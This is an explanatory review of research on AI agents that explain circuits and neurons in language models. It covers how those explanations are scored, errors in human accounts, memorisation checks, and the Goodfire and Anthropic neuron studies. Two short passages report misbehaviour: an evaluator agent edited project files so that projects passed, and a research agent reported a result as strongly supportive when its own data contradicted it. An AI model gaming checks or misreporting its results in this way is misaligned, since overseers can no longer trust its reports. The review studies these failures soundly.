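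In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9, a name mover. In the three prompts the agent cited, the head gave the recipient's name 81 to 87 percent of its attention. Among other tests, the agent then reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head identifies the person who receives an action and promotes that person's name as the next word.

### Three measures of agreement

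After the agent had described every component, Claude sorted the components into groups by their descriptions. GPT-5 then acted as a judge and matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the human ones. Haklay and colleagues calculated three scores:

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose individual explanation the judge matched to the right human group.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** tests the explanations of whole groups. For each of the agent's groups, it takes the share of components that belong to the human group chosen by the judge, and then averages these shares over the groups.
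- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the explanations. It pairs the agent's groups with the human groups in the way that gives the most overlap, and counts the share of components in the overlap.

Suppose human researchers sorted nine heads into three groups: four that steer attention away from John, three name movers, and two "negative" name movers that lower the probability of the names they attend to. An agent puts the four steering heads in one group and the other five heads in another. The judge matches the agent's first group to the steering heads and its second to the name movers. Cluster functionality accuracy is then (4/4 + 3/5) / 2 = 0.8, and component assignment accuracy is (4 + 3) / 9 = 0.78. If the agent had misdescribed the steering heads, cluster functionality accuracy would drop to 0.3 with no change in component assignment accuracy.

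The agent was fairly accurate on these measures but usually fell short of a perfect match. The single-pass version, in which the same model read a fixed set of results, did about as well.

High accuracy is easier to reach on some circuits than on others. A system that gave every component the description of the largest group would score 63 percent for component functionality on the box task, but only 22 percent on the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. Sorting was also somewhat easier because Claude sorted the components separately for each token position, and the components of a human group typically work at the same position.

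### Errors in the human accounts

Some disagreements were due to problems in the human analyses. The published account describes head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 examples from a large text collection. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them.

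With 150 examples, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true share is probably no more than half. This doesn't make the label entirely wrong. The original researchers studied the head on one kind of sentence, where it may behave more regularly. Also, a head that chose tokens at random would rarely reach 42 percent. But the label leaves out what the head does the rest of the time.

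The box task has a larger problem. Its prompts list which object is in which box, then ask about one box. The human account labels 40 of the 64 heads "value fetchers", which should attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the prompts. Six scored 17 percent or less, while picking an object at random in a prompt with seven boxes would score 14 percent. For five heads, the logit lens favoured an incorrect object in more than half of the prompts.

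Patching gave milder results. For every head, replacing its output raised the probability of the correct object by at least 1 percent in no more than 18 percent of the prompts. Few of the heads therefore seem to make the correct answer less likely, although many do not do what their labels imply.

These mistakes affect the agent's score. Head 5 in layer 24 attends most to the correct object in 17 percent of prompts, and its output favours a wrong object in 66 percent. An agent that described this accurately could lose a point for disagreeing with the human label. If the human account is right about a share h of the components, the agent is right about a share a, and their mistakes are independent and never coincide, the expected agreement is

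h × a.

If the human accounts are correct 80 percent of the time (h = 0.8) and the agent's are correct 90 percent of the time (a = 0.9), agreement is 72 percent, even though the agent is more accurate than the people. An agent that repeated the human accounts would score 100 percent.

*MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to find circuits, still treats recovering a published circuit as a sign that the circuit is genuine, because people found the published one independently. It also checks, without relying on human accounts, whether the behaviour collapses without the circuit and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse.

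### Answers from memory

The human accounts were public before Claude Opus 4.1 existed, so its training data could have included them. To check, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the name of the Mary-and-John circuit and one example, without letting it run experiments or use the web. In the published excerpt of its answer, Claude put 16 of the 18 heads in the right group and added two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also gave six of the 18 heads their published roles from memory, although it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

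The agent's ordinary output gave little sign of this knowledge. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. One exception was the single-pass system's description of head 9 in layer 9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Both systems also made mistakes on this circuit, even though Claude could recite most of it, so an imperfect score does not prove that a model worked out its answers from the evidence.

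A model can also guess well without remembering the published analysis. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the box circuit, it replied that it had no specific information, then suggested that some heads link each object to its box, others pass this information along, and later heads look up the right box and copy the object. This guess broadly resembles the human account. Language models solve many tasks by copying and matching tokens, so there are only a few plausible explanations.

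An agent that had to explain a famous neuron such as 3b:379 could repeat the published finding that it detects curves. MAIA's comparison with eight researchers avoided much of this risk, because the researchers described randomly chosen neurons for the study, and their answers could not have been in GPT-4V's training data.

### Adding noise to the evidence

Haklay and colleagues then tested how much both systems relied on experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

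noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At α = 0 the results are unchanged, and at α = 1 they are pure noise. The accuracy of both systems changed little up to α = 0.7 and then fell clearly. If Claude had only been reciting the published account, noise should have made little difference, so both systems must have used the evidence to some extent.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Claude may have fallen back on memory when the results became unreliable, or the results may have remained readable. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that value to a random word such as "teapot". At α = 0.7, "teapot" has a probability of 0.63 and "Mary" still has 0.27. If every prompt has its own shuffle, the top word would vary between prompts while the recipient's name kept appearing second, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.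 At α = 0.9, the name has a probability of only 0.09 and is much easier to overlook.

The drop at high noise doesn't rule out memory either. Claude was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed misleading data even if it remembered the correct label. With clean data, it could have recognised a head from its results and then recalled the label. A more direct test would give Claude one head's results under another head's number. If Claude relied on memorised numbers, it would describe the head with that number instead of the one that produced the results.

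### Circuits without a published answer

Researchers can avoid the problem by using circuits that no model has read about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, assembled 84 circuits from small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One network computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The programs determine the role of each of the 163 components. They left out two versions of the Mary-and-John task because models may have memorised that task.

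Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by changing the component's output. The table shows its results with four backbones. For role tags, the agent chooses from five general types. The most common type covers 44 percent of the components, so always choosing it would give a score of 0.44.

| Backbone | Role tags correct | Description quality (0 to 1) | Tasks identified |
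|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agents often recognised the general type of a component but described its exact role less well. For example, one agent correctly reported that a head computes the running fraction of x's, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the x's. The head attends equally to all earlier tokens.

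Removing the testing stage lowered the share of tasks identified by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the backbone model. This drop is better evidence about the value of experiments than the tie between Haklay and colleagues' two systems, because memory of a published account could not have raised the scores both with and without testing.

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a natural circuit, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The paper describing the circuit came out after the backbone models' reported training cutoffs. It did not give the roles of individual components, so the team determined them experimentally. HyVE described 8 of the 10 components correctly with Claude, 6 with GPT-5.4 and only 1 with Gemini. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's output resembled it. Gemini had identified the most tasks in the artificial circuits,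 so doing well on those does not guarantee doing well on a natural one.

One of Claude's successes depended on a failed prediction. Claude had proposed that one head carries the third number to the end of the sum, but removing the head did not lower the model's accuracy. Claude then suggested that the head was a backup for two others. When it removed all three, accuracy fell further than when it removed only the other two, which fits the role that Khan and colleagues had found. Attention patterns alone would not have distinguished a backup head from a primary one.

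### Right answers without good research

An agent can skip experiments that change a component and observe the effect without being penalised, if only final answers are compared. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, with the same backbone model as HyVE, on 31 of their circuits. Both systems identified 77 percent of the tasks, but Claude Code ran such experiments in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

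Matching can also hide mistakes within a correct answer. When Haklay and colleagues' agent explained head 9 in layer 9, it added that the head encodes sentence structure rather than particular names. It reasoned that patching the head had not transferred specific names. But the agent's logit lens results showed the head strongly predicting a particular name. The patching result could have occurred because the circuit's two other name movers still supplied the original name. A judge could still match the agent's explanation to the name movers.

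In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) check agents' research as well as its conclusions. Their evaluator, also an agent, reruns a project's code and compares the results with the report. In one project, an agent repeated the Mary-and-John analysis and reported a result that "strongly supports" the hypothesis. A correct circuit should keep most of the model's preference for the correct name, but the circuit the agent tested kept −4.2 percent, which means it slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.

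Some human research failed too. The 30 projects in the study included 10 code repositories written by people. One lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. Across all 30 projects, the evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers reported, plus 51 that they missed. Each project had only one human reviewer, so a second person might also have found some of the 51. The evaluator also needed supervision because early versions sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass.

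### Swapping weights instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues propose a test of the agent's groups that needs no human account. If two heads do the same job, replacing the weights of one with those of the other should hardly change the model's output. A head has two sets of weights that they swap separately. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it copies from them. The distance between two heads is

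distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. The team calculated this distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts per task.

A silhouette score then measures how well the groups fit these distances. For each head, let w be its average distance to the other heads in its own group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

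s = (b − w) / max(w, b),

and the score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads. If a head's average distance is 0.1 within its group and 0.3 to the nearest other group, its score is 0.67. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random ones averaged −0.28. So the agent found some real structure, but its groups were much less distinct than the human ones. The human grouping also beat the agent's average on the other four tasks, though only by 0.01 on the colour task. This evidence of a human advantage doesn't depend on the human descriptions being correct.

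The agent's results varied considerably from run to run. Its best grouping for the acronym circuit scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the human grouping. Researchers can compute this score without a human answer, so they could use it to choose among several runs. They would then need a different test to judge the chosen run, because its high score could partly be luck.

The measure has other limits:

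- It ignores the descriptions. An agent that sorted the heads perfectly but swapped the explanations of two groups would get the same score as one that explained everything correctly.
- It covers only attention heads. There is no result for the year task, where four of the components are MLP layers and all eight heads belong to one group, which leaves no second group for comparison.
- It may confuse unimportant heads with similar ones. If neither head has much effect on the output, swapping their weights will change little, whatever the two heads do.
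- It may separate heads that do the same job in different layers, because each head's weights are adapted to the input that its own layer receives.

Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the human groupings in four of the five tasks. In Pythia, score and agreement were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

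Agents can also be tested on how well they predict experimental results, instead of by comparing their explanations with human accounts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, edited prompts to find out what had caused a language model's unexpected behaviour, and asked agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that read only the transcript.

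## Agents on the neurons of large language models

Most agents that study language models describe SAE features or parts of circuits. Researchers had largely stopped trying to describe neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In autumn 2026, two groups returned to neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire used agents to describe neurons in a language model with 35 billion parameters, and two researchers at Anthropic interpreted neurons by what they add to a model's output. Both groups concluded that neurons are simpler than most researchers had believed.

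### One main job per neuron

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the theory that a network stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons when it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic tested the idea by training a small network to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. If large models work the same way, researchers can learn little from a description of one neuron and first have to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder.

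Nick Cammarata, who sorted the curve images for neuron 3b:379 and now works at Goodfire, used to accept this explanation but rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign is one pole. Another 7 percent or so of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

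In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure and the new estimate measure different things. In the earlier project, a neuron did not count as interpretable if GPT-4's description of it predicted its activations badly, even if the neuron had a single job. The new estimate is based on how many jobs a neuron has, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

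He thinks much of what looks like a mixture is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern picks up related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Its history makes the combination seem less arbitrary, but a description still has to include both "iy" and "do it yourself" to predict the activations.

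Other neurons only seemed to mix unrelated functions because of how the tools worked. For the *Titanic* neuron, the tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Parkhamchuk and Payne found the same fault in seven of the 50 Delphi descriptions they checked.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata also withdrew a famous human interpretation he had helped write. In 2020, he and his colleagues found nothing in common among the cat faces, car fronts and cat legs that activate neuron 4e:55. He now says it detects V shapes. The fullest account is *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone. It lists pointed fox faces, flames, car fronts and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat among the things that activate the neuron. Round things, such as balls, wheels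 and round faces, suppress it.

The older interpretation relied partly on images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the neuron. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur, and the researchers thought these were part of what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team made the algorithm follow the activation patterns of real images more closely. The team also studied what suppresses the neuron, which the exemplars can't show.

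The flames and water jets are good evidence for the new reading, because "cats and cars" would not predict them. Still, people can find some common property in almost any set of images after the fact. A stronger test would use images that fit only one of the two descriptions, such as a plain drawing of a V or a cat with a very round face. The curve researchers ran this kind of test with clocks, angles and arcs. The examples given here do not show what share of V shapes activate the neuron, and they do not include cat legs.

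If the new reading is right, an agent that had answered "V shapes" in 2024 would have lost points for disagreeing with the published account. "Cat faces OR car fronts" would have matched that account, and would probably also have done well on MAIA's predictive test, since cat faces and car fronts both activate the neuron. MAIA's instructions include joining separate concepts with "OR", but not looking for a shape that the concepts share.

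Agents did help overturn a second example from the same 2020 paper, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several "dog" neurons. Cammarata's team had agents trace the signal and switch off parts of the circuit. The team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which is as useful for recognising cars as for recognising dogs. People chose the circuit and knew why it mattered, so the agents assisted researchers rather than replacing them.

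Cammarata's team also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons by retraining InceptionV1 with 10 neurons in layer 3b instead of 480. Superposition predicts that the neurons would become a jumble, but according to 高 all ten remained understandable and covered more. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors, each of which had handled a different angle.

### What the critics dispute

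*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to the essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability.

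Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. His reply partly supports Hilton's point. Even a correct description of every neuron wouldn't explain how the neurons together produce a particular answer.

Other work has found less simple neurons. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into narrower subunits, shows three neurons from Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third still had an automated interpretability score of 0.93, so a neuron can score highly even if it responds to more than one kind of text. Three examples are too few to show how common such mixtures are, and larger models may have fewer of them.

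Potts's complaint was partly about evidence, and Goodfire published more of it less than four weeks later.

### How Goodfire's agents describe neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. A neuron in this model computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and its activation is

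a = SiLU(g) × u.

SiLU(g) is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. The first sum therefore works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second sum determines whether the activation is positive or negative.

The team first traced which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later ones use the result. It then grouped activations that are produced and used in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Two texts with little in common can belong to one mode if the network processes them in the same way. MAIA could not have grouped activations this way because it has access only to inputs and activations.

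Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions in ordinary language. To test a description, the team gave it to another model, the judge, which had three main tasks:

- **Detection.** The judge told passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the missing neuron recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from removing it.
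- **Input synthesis.** The judge wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes detection fairly easy. One of the paper's neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The description "US states" would be much too broad, but if one random passage in a hundred mentions another state, and half of the test passages are random, the mistake would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point. Leaving out tornadoes would lower it by two points if they account for 4 percent of the activating passages. Passages about other states, such as Utah and Kansas, would make a harder test.

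An accuracy of 95 percent also means less when the neuron rarely activates. If a share q of all passages activate it, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of passage, then the share of its "yes" answers that are correct is

0.95q / (0.95q + 0.05(1 − q)).

For q = 0.5 this is 95 percent, but for q = 0.01 it is 16 percent. Someone who used the description to search a large collection of text would mostly find false alarms.

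The simulation result is more impressive. Jing Huang and colleagues objected that a description could do well on the older simulation score and still miss what the neuron does in the network, but Goodfire's test measures the effect on the network directly. However, the 73 percent figure is relative to a ceiling. Suppose removing a neuron does 10 units of damage, and a simulation can restore at most 8 in the test. Restoring 5.8 units would then count as 73 percent, although it undoes only 58 percent of the damage. Some of the recovery might also not depend on the description. The judge might restore a fair amount just by predicting the neuron's average strong activation wherever the neuron should activate strongly. A baseline that ignores the description, as Chen recommends, would show how much of the recovery happens without it.

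To succeed at input synthesis, the judge needs a description of something the neuron responds to, and it can't succeed by copying a known exemplar. But the judge can still succeed with a passage that leaves out a second trigger or mentions the first ten times. MAIA's underwater image also activated its neuron more strongly than every exemplar did, even though MAIA's description of that neuron was too specific.

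None of these tests compares the agents with people. Tigges and colleagues list one more test, in which modes have to be classified, but they list no test of descriptions by human researchers. The results are evidence that agents can write informative descriptions of neurons in a modern language model, but it is unknown whether a person with the same tools would reach 85 or 99 percent in detection.

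### How much the weak activations matter

The results concern strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The same focus hurt MAIA in Oikarinen and colleagues' evaluation, but Tigges and colleagues offer a justification for it. When they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 activations for each token and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by just 2.9 percent. If the weak activations do so little, a description can omit them and lose little. In the image classifier ResNet-50, by contrast, the top tenth of images accounted for only 31 percent of a neuron's effect.

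An earlier study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had pointed to the same conclusion. It found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, which removes one reason to prefer the features. Sarah Schwettmann, one of the study's researchers, also worked on MAIA.

The figure of 92.2 percent comes from a single model, and it leaves out a subnetwork that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that once this shared part is included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together brings that down to 12 percent for the same loss. The study then measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by 2.9 percent. These are the results for the four families without separate subnetworks:

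| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, down from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons they need still grows. As models get larger, it may therefore be easier to ignore each neuron most of the time, but harder to follow the computation behind a single word.

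inneratom-ai also raises a problem with models that split their work between subnetworks. A neuron there sees only the tokens that the router sends to it, so it can look selective because of the router's sorting. In two such models, sorting the same tokens by a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of subnetwork depends much less on the token. A test of Cammarata's 90 percent figure is still to come.

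testingthewaters (2026) also objects to the texts used to test explanations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* argues that an explanation is valuable if it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests, as a standard, that an explanation should be more informative than reading the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues' agents with access to activations did not meet a similar standard.

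### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), studied which words a neuron's contribution makes more likely. A neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed list of numbers w by its activation a and adds the result to the running representation of each token. Its contribution therefore always points along w or, when the activation is negative, along −w. To find the words it makes more likely, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages over many positions in text how a small change inside the model affects later stages.

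One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" in response to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of what activates the neuron would look like a jumble of computer security and the New Testament, but its output reveals one simple function. The automated description from Transluce's describer doesn't mention John, although that describer had matched a human expert on automated metrics. A describer can therefore perform at expert level on such metrics and still miss what a neuron does.

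In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Because this figure counts individual cases, a neuron could still add one concept in some texts and another elsewhere, for instance through its positive and negative poles. The figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions contribute very noisy values to the J-lens average, and built a version that mostly discards them.

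Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent concepts related to the fact. An agent that explained each neuron perfectly would still have to work out how they combine.

The second Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether the neurons are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. Shone and Dunlap report that the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but needed no such examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an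 auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

This kind of test avoids some of the trouble with scoring descriptions, because researchers can check directly whether a neuron picks out harmful text. It also fits the field's direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term plan of fully decomposing models and towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. The natural next step would be to have a human researcher choose neurons from the same evidence and compare the resulting detectors with the agent's.

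### What simpler neurons would change

If most neurons have one main job, describing them becomes easier for agents and people alike, and a tie between the two becomes less informative. Suppose that 90 percent of neurons are easy, and that both an agent and an expert describe 98 percent of those correctly. On the hard ones, the expert succeeds 80 percent of the time and the agent 40 percent. Their overall success rates are

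expert: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 96.2 percent,
agent: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 92.2 percent.

A study of 100 random neurons would include only ten hard ones, so it could easily miss this difference, even though the expert is twice as good on the hard ones, where skill matters. A fair comparison would deliberately include many neurons like 4e:55, whose triggers look unrelated until someone finds the shape they share.

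Simpler neurons would also make quantity the bottleneck instead of skill, which would favour agents. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply it has about 1.3 million neurons. At ten minutes each, one person would need around 110 working years to describe them, while thousands of agents could work at once. Most of the easy neurons might not need an agent, since a single pass over the exemplars could be enough.

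People would also struggle to read the results. Predicting each token involves 286,000 neurons, so a person who spent five seconds on each description would need almost 400 hours to get through those for a single token. Other agents would therefore have to do most of the reading, and a description that suits them may not be the one a person finds clearest.
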